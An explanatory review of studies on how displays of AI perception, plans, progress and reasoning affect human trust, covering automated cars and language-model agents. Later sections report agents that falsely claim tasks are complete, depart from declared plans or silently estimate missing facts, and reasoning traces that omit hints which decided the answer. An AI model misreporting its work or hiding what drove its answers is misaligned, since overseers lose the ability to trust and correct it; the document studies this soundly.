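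The evidence for these combined effects is weak, however (p = 0.046 and p = 0.023). The researchers ran dozens of tests, so a few such results would probably occur by chance. The evidence for the drop in trust is stronger (p = 0.001), but the drop appears only when the four groups that saw the path are compared with the four that didn't. No two of the eight groups differed significantly in trust.

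Colley and colleagues interpret the lower ratings as a sign that people who saw the plain video trusted the car too much. This is plausible for the prediction display, because the network did misjudge some pedestrians, and people who saw its circles thought less of the car's ability to recognise pedestrians. But they also rated the steering lower, although the drive was identical. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a bad impression of one feature spreads to others.

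The effect of the planned path is harder to explain as a correction, because hand-drawn arrows contain no planning errors to discover. It is also unclear how much trust would have been appropriate, because the footage apparently came from an ordinary car with a human driver, which left no automated driving to compare the ratings with.

### Planned paths in later experiments

A year later, the same research group at Ulm University got the opposite result. *Effects of Uncertain Trajectory Prediction Visualization in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Speidel and colleagues, 2023) reports two online video studies. The first, with 280 people, compared ways of drawing an uncertain path and found that colour conveyed the uncertainty best. The second, with 238 people, used footage from a real prototype and the output of working prediction and planning software. In that study, showing the planned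 path raised trust, and showing other vehicles' predicted paths made people feel safer.

The source of the arrows might explain the difference, since paths from a working planner may fit the car's movements better than arrows drawn afterwards. The 2022 videos also included the unreliable pedestrian symbols. But the studies differed in too many ways to be sure. They do show that displaying the plan doesn't always affect trust in the same way, even among similar participants watching similar videos.

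Later papers don't always report the conflict accurately. In *Multi-Session User Experience Assessments of Computationally Optimized Automated Vehicle Functionality Visualizations*, Colley, Jansen and colleagues (2026) cite the 2022 experiment as evidence that displaying the planned path increased trust, but it found the opposite. They may have confused it with the 2023 experiment.

In one experiment, software adjusted 16 display settings, including whether the planned path appeared and how large and opaque it was, based on each user's ratings of trust, perceived safety, mental load and several other qualities. Seventy-four people took part over three days. Among those whose display kept adapting, average ratings rose from 4.3 to 4.7 out of 5 for trust and from 4.1 to 4.7 for predictability. Because the software also adjusted settings unrelated to the path, the path's own effect is unknown.

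A more basic problem is that the software adjusts the display until people report more trust, regardless of whether that trust is warranted. In a real car, it might learn to hide the outlines because they flicker, even though a passenger should see the flickering. Colley and colleagues acknowledge that all their measures were subjective and that they did not test outcomes such as actual safety.

People ask to see the car's plan. In the experiment by Jansen and colleagues, 50 participants watched driving videos with imperfect detection and pedestrian predictions, twice a day for three days. Their reported trust rose over that time, but they had mixed reactions to inconsistencies in the displays and wanted the car to show its intended path as well. In the 2022 experiment, people who hadn't seen the path were more likely to want information about the car's manoeuvres. But wanting information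 is weak evidence that it will help, since the same experiment found lower trust among people who got it.

Pedestrians can also use a vehicle's planned path. *Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction in Shared Spaces* (2025) describes a test in which automated vehicles projected their intended paths for people walking among them. Judging from the test statistics, there were 19 participants. They trusted the vehicles more with the projection. Without it, some thought a vehicle stopping to give way had broken down. But when a vehicle changed from one movement to another, which is when pedestrians most need to know what it will do, nine participants had trouble reading the projection quickly and their trust dipped.

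*Uncertainty on Display* (2025) examined a different output, the vehicle's confidence that it had detected a pedestrian. People trusted the vehicle more when it displayed high confidence. In interviews, twelve participants said they would trust a vehicle more if it communicated its uncertainty, which one saw as a sign of honesty, while eight said they would trust it less. One participant said that a figure like 20% made them question the vehicle's actions. That seems the right response, because a pedestrian should not step in front of a car that is only 20% sure it has detected them.

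### Vague and specific explanations

A car can also reveal what it perceives by naming what it has detected. In *A Transparency Paradox?*, Omeiza, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2024) put 39 people in a driving simulator with a virtual-reality headset. Each person took three automated drives of about four or five minutes, in varying order, while a voice announced objects on the road and gave reasons for the car's actions.

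On one drive the spoken explanations were vague. Pedestrians were "road users", everything else that moved was a "vehicle", and a traffic light was a "traffic sign", with no colour given. On the other two drives the explanations were specific, such as "stopping because cyclist stopped on my lane". One of these drives had a single error in 22 explanations, a car described as a van. The other had 12 errors in 24, including a green light described as switched off. The researchers inserted the errors deliberately and ensured that none affected the driving.

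| Average rating (1–7 unless noted) | Vague | Specific, 5% errors | Specific, 50% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived safety | 4.89 | 4.93 | 3.86 |
| Anxiety | 2.81 | 2.79 | 3.93 |
| Wish to take over | 2.79 | 3.31 | 3.87 |
| Button presses per drive | 2.26 | 1.64 | 4.90 |

Participants pressed the button when the car's decisions or explanations made them feel confused, anxious or unsafe. They couldn't take over the driving, so the third row shows only their wish to do so. None of the questions were directly about trust.

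Specific explanations exposed the errors, and anxiety was significantly higher on the drive with many errors than on the other two. When errors were rare, people felt as calm with specific explanations as with vague ones, so detail alone did not make them anxious. With specific explanations, people felt significantly less safe on the drive with many errors than on the drive with one error, but neither differed significantly from the drive with vague explanations. The wish to take over was significantly stronger on the drive with many errors than on the drive with vague explanations (p = 0.017), but not significantly stronger than on the drive with one error (p = 0.61).

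Comments after the drives support this reading. Twenty-five of the 39 participants called the explanations implausible when half of them were wrong, compared with three when only one was wrong. Six people found the vague wording unintelligible.

The experiment didn't test vague explanations with accurate and inaccurate perception separately. If the vague wording hid every error and no error changed the driving, the two drives would have looked and sounded the same to a passenger, which makes the omission less important. It is also a good argument against vague explanations, because passengers would feel as safe in a car that misidentified half of what it described as in one that got nearly everything right.

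### When lower trust is a success

The many errors in the explanations gave passengers good reason to be more anxious, even though that car drove as safely as the others. The passengers didn't know that the researchers had made the errors harmless. A few minutes without a collision is weak evidence of safety, because even a dangerous car would usually manage that. Twelve false statements out of 24 are much stronger evidence that something is wrong with the car's perception. Omeiza and colleagues point out that on real roads, confusing one kind of road user with another could lead a car to plan badly, because a bicycle and a motorcycle can look alike but move differently.

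One objection to warning passengers is that, unlike the truck's supervisor, who can cancel a delivery, they can't do anything about the problem, so a warning would only worry them. This is persuasive for trivial errors. If the car mistakes a van for a bus, a developer needs to know, but a passenger loses little by not being told. The objection is less persuasive when the car can't tell whether a traffic light is working. Passengers in a real car could ask to get out or choose another way to travel next time, and they need an accurate idea of the car's abilities to make those decisions.

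Where drivers can take over, their behaviour is a better test of a display than their trust ratings. Colley and colleagues describe two older experiments. In one, Helldin and colleagues gave drivers a set of bars showing how well the automation could cope. In the other, Beller and colleagues showed drivers a simple face-like symbol when the automation reached its limits. Both displays helped drivers take back control earlier, but trust fell in Helldin's experiment and rose in Beller's. If the drivers were right to take over, both displays succeeded, which the changes in trust alone would not have shown.

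For the same reason, we can't tell from the lower trust in the 2022 video study whether its displays worked. To find out, researchers would have to vary both how safely the car drives and what it displays, then see whether people step in at the right times.

### Passengers who cannot see the display

Nearly all of these displays are useless to a blind passenger. For *Designing for Dignity while Driving*, Ma, Gomez and colleagues (2025) held six focus groups with 16 blind and low-vision people in Australia. Part of each session took place in a people carrier on ordinary roads. A human driver, who did not speak to the participants, stood in for the automation.

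A sighted passenger who feels the car brake hard can look up and see the cause, such as a cyclist. One participant wanted to be able to ask the car, "what just happened?" Another recalled being reassured when a companion explained that someone had pulled out in front of them. Participants also wanted to know about turns, delays and detours, and some wanted to help choose the route.

Many focus group participants were ready to trust a driverless car from the start. They described their existing travel as "blind faith", since they already depend on drivers they can't see, but said that a bad experience or two could damage their confidence. Ma and colleagues infer that passengers may blame the whole vehicle for an unexplained manoeuvre, because it has no individual driver. The focus groups did not test this, but it is plausible. A passenger frightened by a taxi driver can hope for a better one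 next time, but every car in a driverless fleet may run the same software.

Describing everything aloud would not solve the problem, because participants wanted most information on demand. One said that a constant stream would cause stress and anxiety. Some felt that descriptions of things they could neither see nor act on were almost "mocking" them. One participant asked what purpose a message served unless it required some action, which is similar to the objection about anxious passengers in the simulator.

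Colley, Aescht and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Auditory Information for People With Visual Impairments*, tested how much information a car should give by sound. Thirty-five people, 12 of them with visual impairments, watched three videos of the same simulated ride. The dashboard stayed the same, but the speech and sounds varied. With safety signals only, average trust was 3.10 out of 5. When the car also announced its manoeuvres and route changes, trust rose to 3.97. When it added landmarks and a description of the destination, trust was 3.94.

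The spoken announcements in the middle version are comparable to a display of the planned path, but they raised trust, whereas the hand-drawn arrows of 2022 had lowered it. They also explained the car's actions, such as a detour because of roadworks, which the arrows couldn't do. Participants with visual impairments rated the fullest version as less practical than the middle one, although one blind participant wanted much more detail, such as the car's speed and the share of the journey completed. The study included only 12 participants with visual impairments, so the evidence about their preferences is tentative.

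A sighted participant pointed out that if a car normally plays a sound when it detects a pedestrian, passengers may worry when they see someone and hear nothing. The car may have missed the person, or the sound may only be late. This problem applies to every display of detection. Once a car signals some of what it detects, people will draw conclusions from what it leaves out, so delays and gaps in the display can reduce trust even if the driving software has made no mistake.

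### What videos, simulators and road trials can establish

Online videos are cheap enough for large samples, and every participant sees exactly the same drive, so they are suitable for comparing displays, such as the eight versions in the 2022 study. But viewers feel no braking, face no danger and have nothing to control. Video studies can therefore establish how a display affects first impressions of a car, but they provide little evidence about reliance.

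Simulators let researchers stage errors that would be unethical on a public road, and measure takeovers as well as ratings. Omeiza and colleagues did not allow takeovers, so that everyone would experience the same drives. Because participants in a simulator are in no real danger, someone who sits calmly through a string of errors in a headset might not do so in traffic.

On the road, passengers feel the car move and know that a collision would be real. Flohr et al. and Kim et al. both published tests in real vehicles in 2023. According to Colley et al., displays of detected objects and the planned path made the rides more useful and pleasant for passengers. But road studies are harder to control because traffic differs from one trip to the next. Many, including Flohr's and Ma's, also use a human driver in place of the automation. Passengers in those studies may be responding partly to a person's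 smooth driving, and the results can't show whether a display helps people notice the mistakes of real software.

Passengers in driverless taxis such as Waymo's rely on real driving software and face real risk. Participants in the study by Ma and colleagues watched a Waymo promotional video before their ride, and they criticised the honking that some robotaxis use to help blind passengers find them. One man said the sound stopped before he could work out where it was coming from. Ratings from robotaxi passengers would come from people who already trust the service enough to use it. An operator could get better evidence by randomly varying the display between rides and recording how often passengers ask the car to stop, call for help or book again.

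## Experiments with plans written by language-model agents

Many software agents built on language models write their plans in ordinary sentences. Unlike a passenger, who can see a car's planned path but can't change it, users of some of these agents can edit the plan before the agent acts. This should be a good time to catch a mistake, because correcting a sentence is much easier than reversing an action such as a payment.

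### How a plan-then-execute agent works

He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025), in *Plan-Then-Execute*, built an assistant of this kind for everyday errands. It works in five stages:

1. The user describes a task, such as setting an alarm for 7:30 every weekday and then moving Thursday's to 8:00 in the evening.
2. The language model writes a plan with numbered steps and substeps. The alarm plan has three main steps: set the weekday alarm, cancel Thursday's and set the new one.
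3. The user may rewrite, add, delete or split steps.
4. The model turns each main step into one tool call, which is a structured command to another program, such as "create alarm" with the hour and minute filled in.
5. The user may approve the call, give feedback so that the model tries again, or fill in the command by hand. The program then runs it.

Unlike an explanation added afterwards, the plan helps control what the assistant does. If the user deletes the second step, the assistant no longer has an instruction to cancel Thursday's alarm. But the model can still misinterpret a good step. Of 717 runs that had a top-rated plan, 235 ended in a wrong result. In nearly half of those, the model got a detail of the command wrong, and in nearly half it failed to produce a valid command. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) uses the term "goal-plan-execution gap" for failures that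 arise when an agent turns a goal into a plan, or a plan into actions.

The gap can be wider in agents with a looser design, which receive the plan as text but choose each action based on the last result. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (Oota, Herrera and colleagues, 2026) tested three recent models in agents of this kind on four benchmarks. Depending on the model and benchmark, the agents carried out the declared steps in order, with extra actions allowed in between, in 12% to 68% of runs. They followed long plans least often. On one web-browsing benchmark, DeepSeek-V4 followed 39% of its plans with four or five steps, but 6% of those with more than ten.

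An agent may be right to depart from its plan if it discovers something that makes the plan obsolete. Still, when Oota and colleagues made the software enforce the kind of plan the model had chosen, success rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software repairs. Some of the household gain probably came from the method that worked best there, which tries several plans and keeps the most promising result.

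Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, analysed 21,120 runs by coding agents and found that the agents performed worse with a poor plan than with none. Users who approve plans therefore need to be able to recognise a poor one.

### Whether people can recognise a flawed plan

He and colleagues tested this with 248 people recruited through Prolific, a website for paid research participants. Everyone did the same six tasks in a simulation, in random order. There were four groups of about 60 people, which differed in whether participants could edit the plans and whether they could correct the assistant's tool calls. Participants who couldn't make these changes had to accept what the assistant did. Participants earned a bonus of £0.05 for each high-quality plan and each correct result.

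Participants answered yes or no when asked whether they trusted that executing each plan could provide a correct outcome. Their calibrated trust was 1 if they trusted a plan that the researchers had rated 5 out of 5 or distrusted one rated lower, and 0 otherwise. Three of the original plans had flaws.

| Task | Flaw in the original plan | Calibrated trust in the plan (range over four groups) | Correct results with no user involvement |
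|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Two transactions in one main step | 0.11–0.27 | 0% |
| Pay a credit card | No step to look up the full card number | 0.11–0.21 | 78% |
| Book a TV repair | A last step that matches no tool | 0.03–0.10 | 44% |
| Set alarms | None | 0.80–0.97 | 95% |
| Book flights | None | 0.82–0.90 | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | None | 0.75–0.85 | 6% |

Calibrated trust averaged about 0.50 in every group. That looks like guessing, but guessing would have produced scores near 0.50 on each task. The actual pattern shows that people trusted nearly every plan. For a flawed plan, the score is the share of people who distrusted it, so a score of 0.03 means that 97% trusted it. Among participants who couldn't edit, the scores imply that people trusted the flawed plans 87% of the time and the sound ones also 87% of the time. Someone who trusts everything scores exactly 0.50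 when half the plans are sound. (The calculation is less exact for participants who could edit, because some had changed a plan's quality before they rated it.)

The scouting robot's confidence figures tended to drop when the robot was wrong, so its teammates had reason to doubt particular verdicts. These plans had no such signal. All six had the same tidy, numbered structure and covered most of what the user had asked for, and He and colleagues think this is why people trusted them.

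Participants had some excuse, though. The currency plan listed both transactions, and its only flaw was that it put them under one main step, when this assistant makes one call per step. The tutorial explained the rule, but a reader who simply compared the plan with the request would have found nothing missing. The repair plan's flaw was an unnecessary step at the end. Only the credit card plan lacked something the task needed, and it usually worked anyway.

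The scoring also fits the question poorly, because participants judged whether the plan could lead to a correct outcome but were scored against the quality of its text. The Japan plan, for example, was sound and included a step asking the user to choose an itinerary. When the assistant ran without user involvement, it usually picked one that didn't match the request. Someone who foresaw this and distrusted the plan would have been right about the result but counted as miscalibrated. The study is therefore strong evidence that people couldn't tell these plans apart, but weaker evidence that they were wrong to trust the flawed ones.

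### What editing the plan changed

Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Editing did not make them better at deciding which plans to trust. Neither editing plans nor correcting tool calls significantly changed scores on any of the four trust subscales, which covered competence, predictability, the developers' intentions and general trust in the system.

Editing did help with the currency plan. Some people split the overloaded step, and correct results rose from none to between 10% and 13%. But people also damaged plans that were already good. The average rating of the alarm plan fell from 5.0 to 4.3 in one editing group and 4.8 in the other, and ratings of the flight and Japan plans fell too. This is partly inevitable, since a plan that starts at 5 out of 5 can only get worse, but the damage to the alarm plan also reduced correct results, from 95% and 89%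 in the groups that couldn't edit to 75% and 82% in the groups that could.

People who edited plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They were also less confident in the plans, but their doubts did not match which plans were flawed. One participant who found planning hard wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

Correcting tool calls was more useful, at least for the Japan trip, where correct results rose from about 5% to 23% when people could intervene during execution. At that point they could compare the itinerary the assistant had chosen with what they had asked for, while the plan had shown only that the assistant would choose one.

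### Plans that people can check line by line

People do better when they can check for themselves whether a plan will succeed. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 30 people plans for a robot that uses two grippers to move balls between rooms. Participants could see where everything started and where it had to end up, so with patience they could trace each move.

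Some of the plans came from a classical planner, a program that searches possible sequences of moves until it finds one that reaches the goal. Its plans were always right. The rest came from GPT-4o, in three versions: one that gave only a plan, one that added an explanation, and one that let the participant ask for a revision. By design, half of each version's plans were right. Participants judged two plans from each of the four planners and earned a bonus for accepting good plans and rejecting bad ones.

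Correctness had the clearest effect on trust. Before learning whether a plan was correct, people rated their trust at 5.68 out of 7 for the classical planner and 3.97 for the plain language model. Afterwards, the ratings were 6.27 and 3.85. The difference between the planners was significant both times. The earlier ratings may partly reflect what people had learned from the same planner's previous plan. But participants also judged 76% of the plain model's plans correctly without being told the answer, so the plans themselves gave some evidence of whether they were correct. In the errands experiment, by contrast, people judging a plan would have had to predict how the software would interpret each step.

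Explanations raised the share of correct judgements from 76% to 88% (p = 0.020) without significantly changing trust. The comparison is unfair, however, because the explanation stated whether the plan was right and, if not, what was wrong with it. People with explanations read this before accepting or rejecting the plan, while people with the plain model decided before seeing the answer. The experiment therefore provides very little evidence about explanations that a model writes itself. The improvement is less surprising than the 12% of judgements that people with explanations still got wrong.

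Participants revised a plan by choosing one of two lines, and the model rewrote everything from there. Trust averaged 4.45 after the revision and 3.85 for the plain model, while the share of correct judgements was 69% after the revision and 76% for the plain model. Neither difference was significant. Chen, Yang and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed the revision had corrected the plan. If a larger experiment confirmed this, revision features would be a concern, because the same model writes the new version and can make the same kinds of mistake.

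### What carries over to current agents

The errands assistant used GPT-3.5-turbo, and agents are now far more capable, so its error rates are a poor basis for predicting theirs. A current agent would rarely fail to produce a valid command for setting an alarm, and many can make several calls for one step, which would remove the flaw in the currency plan.

In *A Good Plan is Hard to Find* (2025), 126 people used plans written by language models to answer 300 multi-step questions. They were about as successful with plans they liked as with plans they disliked. They tended to prefer plans that were short and resembled the question, but neither feature predicted which plans would help. Training models on such preferences could therefore make their plans more appealing without making them more useful. People may well be drawn to plausible plans from other systems too, because the attraction depends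 on the reader as well as the model.

As agents become more reliable, someone who trusts every plan will score close to 1 for calibrated trust. Trusting every plan is a sensible way to save time when the agent is setting alarms, but when it is making bank transfers, a few missed failures may matter more than all the successes.

Some direct evidence comes from studies of newer models. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of Magentic-UI, a web-browsing agent whose users can edit its plan, take over the browser and approve actions that can't be undone. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

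In the first experiment, people used these controls themselves. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of those ten, the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it, and only three of the six participants noticed. The plan could not have shown this problem, because it arose during execution.

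The next study compared ways of summarizing finished runs by GPT-4o. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65% with a checklist of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The tasks differed between displays, so the size of the gap is uncertain. People who accepted wrong answers often justified it by saying that the process looked reasonable. A flowchart can show that the agent visited the right website without showing that it misread the price.

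The last study used GPT-5 and combined the checklist with links to the evidence. Accuracy was 77%, compared with 73% for the ordinary display, a difference Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not consider meaningful. People who caught an error did so faster, in 230 seconds instead of 271. But people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in their decision, at 4.8 out of 7 instead of 3.6. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement contributed, since some were wrong. With only 12 people, the size of this increase in confidence is very uncertain, but we would expect it if a reasonable-looking process still reassures people when a better model produces it.

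### Plan previews and the timing of checks

A preview can help even if people aren't good at judging plans. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but once a problematic action was visible, people using those strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping it. Settling the plan in advance probably prevents some problematic actions without making supervisors much more alert to the rest. Participants rated no strategy best on every measure, and differences in trust depended on the context.

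*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) examined websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with hidden terms. People who supervised an agent were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. But they had to divide their attention between the agent's written plan and the live browser, which the common split-screen layout shows side by side during execution.

Checks during a task can limit the damage from mistakes that a plan doesn't reveal. If an agent takes ten steps with a 5% chance of an error at each, about 40% of runs will contain at least one error. If the user looks only at the end, a mistake in the second step may spoil the eight that follow. Approving all ten steps avoids this but is tedious. Fewer checks are worthwhile if the chance of an error falls to 0.5% per step, because only about 5% of runs then go wrong. *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and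 colleagues, 2026) presents a model that places checks where they should minimise the total time, including the time to diagnose a mistake, correct it and redo the work. Of 48 participants, 39 preferred these intermediate checks to a single one at the end, and tasks took 13.5% less time on average.

### Approval prompts in current agents

Most approval prompts show the user a single command, as one line of code, instead of a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that the most informative displays, such as plans and previews of file changes, accompany the rarest kinds of approval.

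Such prompts can be nearly impossible to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a setup script. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. The paper analyses 290 incident reports and attributes 105 partly to problems with user review. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompts didn't give users enough information to decide. The two problems are connected, because people who face hundreds of uninformative prompts have a good reason to turn them off.

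Automatic approval is a poor measure of trust, and it doesn't always mean less supervision. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turn on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them probably watch for trouble instead of approving each action. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed said they paid close attention to permission requests, but self-reports don't show how closely they actually looked or how many harmful requests they would have refused.

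Approval steps also matter to people for reasons other than catching errors. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes an agent that schedules language practice. One day it proposes a time and waits for the user to agree, and another day it adds the session to the calendar and tells the user afterward. The slot is free and nothing goes wrong, but a single intervention at the wrong level of approval sharply reduced participants' trust. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), students objected when an agent sent an email before showing it to them, even though they knew it was going to a test account.

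These reactions complicate the finding that correctness drives trust. In the ball-moving experiment, participants only had to judge whether a plan worked, and the question of what the robot was allowed to do didn't arise. When an agent can send messages and change calendars, people also want to decide what it may do. A preview gives them that chance, whether or not they find mistakes in it.

### Progress displays

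While an agent is running, its user may see only a short progress report. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, Wang, Wang and Wu (2026) tested whether such reports are accurate. Their agents handled simulated customer-support cases and had to label each message with the stage of the task: gathering information, ready to act, partly done or completed. The researchers compared these labels with the actual state of the customer's account and equipment.

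GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 labelled more than 90% of messages correctly before they acted and almost 90% after they had finished, but only 6% to 12% in between. Among the models that were least accurate in the middle of a task, most wrong labels were for a stage that was already over. The rest were premature claims of completion, which are more dangerous because they can end the task. In one case, a customer needed a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second, but the agent declared the job finished at 27.5 and the software stopped.

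The newest models made a different mistake, which was to report that work remained on finished tasks. GPT-6 Astra was right every time in the middle of a task, once the researchers had removed formatting that their software couldn't read. After the task was complete, it was right only 48% of the time, and all its errors were of this kind. Claude Opus 5 showed a similar pattern. A user who believes such a report loses some time checking finished work, which is usually better than trusting unfinished work. But a user who often sees "partly done" on a finished task may start to ignore the label, even when it is true.

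Wang, Wang and Wu did not test how people respond to these reports, but their results suggest that designers should measure progress from the state of the task wherever they can. Displaying the measured speed beside the required speed would have shown the customer that the job wasn't finished, whatever the agent reported.

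## Experiments with displayed reasoning

Before answering a hard question, most current language models write a long reasoning trace, in which they try approaches, check results and abandon dead ends. Many products show the trace, or a summary of it, while the user waits. The trace is often not an accurate record of how the model reached its answer, which limits its value as evidence about whether to trust that answer.

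Plans and computed confidence figures are more clearly connected to what a system does than reasoning traces are. The errands assistant's plan helped control its actions, so deleting a step removed an instruction. Outcome assessment uses a fixed formula, so anyone with the simulation results can recalculate it. A trace can also influence the answer, because the model generates each word from all the text before it. But the model also does much computation that never appears as text, and this may determine the answer regardless of what the trace contains.

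*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) explains that the developers of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, rewarded correct answers in the right format without directly considering the content of the reasoning traces. A trace full of mistakes could therefore earn the full reward if the answer was right. Many products also don't show users the original trace. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries instead. A summary can misrepresent the trace, which can itself misrepresent the model's computation.

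### Faithfulness and how researchers test it

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) calls a trace faithful when it reflects the intermediate information the model relied on to reach its answer. Validity is a separate property, which is whether the reasoning is correct. Suppose the doughnut truck's planner is a language model, and its trace recommends the northern road because the sensor there is silent. If that is the model's real reason but the sensor is broken, the trace is faithful but its conclusion is unsound, and a supervisor who knows the sensor is broken can catch the mistake. If the model chose the northern road only because a note in its instructions recommended it, the trace is unfaithful, even if everything in it about the sensor is true.

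A valid mathematical proof establishes its result however the model came up with it, so someone checking the proof can ignore whether it is faithful to the model's actual reasoning. Faithfulness does matter to someone deciding whether to trust the model with the next problem, because an influence that the displayed reasoning leaves out may also affect the next answer.

Barez and colleagues set a stricter standard, which *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (2026) summarizes as procedural soundness, causal relevance and completeness. They found that current methods of producing traces often fail all three. The trace that leaves out the note about the northern road is incomplete by this standard.

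Reading a trace can't establish that it is faithful, so researchers change something and watch what happens to the answer. The best-known test uses a hint:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint in the prompt, such as "An expert thinks the answer is B."
3. If the answer changes to B, check whether the trace mentions the hint.

Turpin and colleagues (2023) and *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) both reported tests of this kind. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, summarize both as showing that models frequently use a planted hint without mentioning it. This is good evidence that a trace can omit a decisive influence, but weaker evidence about ordinary questions, which rarely contain such a hint.

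Other tests corrupt or remove a step in the trace. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't depend on that step. Lanham and colleagues found signs of unfaithful traces this way, especially in larger models. Boppana and colleagues (2026) found that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer, but Emmons and colleagues (2025) found that traces tend to be faithful when the model needs the reasoning to succeed. If both are right, traces are more trustworthy on hard problems than on easy ones, though people also find the traces for hard problems hardest to check.

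Du and colleagues measured the importance of each step without editing anything. They stopped a trace before and after the step, had the model continue 50 times from each point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. The step's importance, which they call its advantage, is

A = Q − V

where V is the share of continuations that reach the original answer before the step and Q is the share after it. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made an error. The first remark changed nothing. The second led it to a wrong sign in the position of a point, and the share rose from about 52% to about 94%, an advantage of 0.42. To a reader, the two remarks look equally important.

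Steps that clearly shifted the share by more than 10 percentage points were fairly rare. Du and colleagues asked other language models to identify these steps from the text. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but fell well short of the best achievable score. Special training helped a lot with traces that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right one.

These experiments used small models and mostly mathematical problems, and no people judged the steps. A low advantage also doesn't prove a step is padding. If the model would almost always write an equivalent line at that point, the share is already high before the line appears, so even a necessary step can score zero.

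### When people know something the AI doesn't

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) reports an experiment on whether displayed reasoning helps people decide when to overrule an AI. The 752 participants, recruited on Prolific, played hiring managers. For each candidate, they made a first decision, read the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision, earning $0.075 for each correct one. They and the AI had the same ten past decisions to learn from.

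For the first 20 candidates, participants saw the same ratings as the AI, for education and experience. For the next 20, they also saw a rating for personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. A formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined who should be hired. The researchers chose the weights so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the extra rating and less accurate than people with it.

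One group saw only a message that the AI was thinking. A second group saw a brief line of reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a third saw that line followed by two more that led to the same recommendation.

| Measure | No reasoning | Brief | Extensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the AI, same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreement with the AI, extra rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
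| Gain in accuracy from the extra rating (points) | 18.2 | 16.2 | 15.0 |

Reasoning raised agreement by 4.0 to 4.4 points when participants had the extra rating and by 1.3 to 2.0 points when they didn't, even though the extra rating gave them better reason to disagree. All the differences from the no-reasoning group were significant except the one for brief reasoning with the same information (p = 0.053). Chen and colleagues describe the change as higher trust, but they measured agreement, which is a form of reliance.

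The extra rating made every group more accurate, but it helped less when people saw reasoning. The extensive group's gain fell short by 3.2 points. Reasoning probably did this group a small amount of harm, but that doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because the gain is the change in accuracy between the two halves of the experiment. Following a more accurate AI more often should have improved the group's decisions in the first half, leaving less room for a gain. But agreement with the AI rose by only 2.0 points in that half. If reasoning never made people less likely to follow the AI, it can have raised their accuracy by 2.0 points at most, so at least 1.2 points of the shortfall must come from worse decisions in the second half.

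The length of the displayed reasoning did not affect whether people agreed with the recommendation, although older research on persuasion would predict that more elaborate arguments are more persuasive. The longer version only added arguments for the same recommendation, so a long trace that switches between two answers might have a different effect.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

The hiring study's agreement figures combine good and bad advice, but Palod and colleagues counted the two separately. They recruited 125 high-school graduates and gave them maths, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. Participants could follow an argument but could seldom solve the problem themselves. Each judged eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned $0.25 for each correct judgement.

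Five groups of 25 people took part. One group saw only the answer. Each of the others also saw either the full trace, a summary of it, an explanation written afterwards to defend the answer, or an explanation with arguments for and against it. In the table, "gap" is the percentage of right answers that people accepted minus the percentage of wrong ones they accepted. It is 0 for someone who accepts both equally often and 100 for someone who always judges correctly.

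| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap (points) | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 | 60.4% |
| Summary of trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 | 56.2% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 | 58.3% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and that traces persuade people whether or not the answer is right. Their figures don't support so sharp a contrast. Compared with the answer alone, the full trace led people to accept many more right answers and about the same share of wrong ones, so the gap between the two acceptance rates was as large as with the two-sided explanation. Summaries also led people to accept slightly more right answers and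 slightly fewer wrong ones. Only the one-sided explanation led people to accept more wrong answers than the answer alone did.

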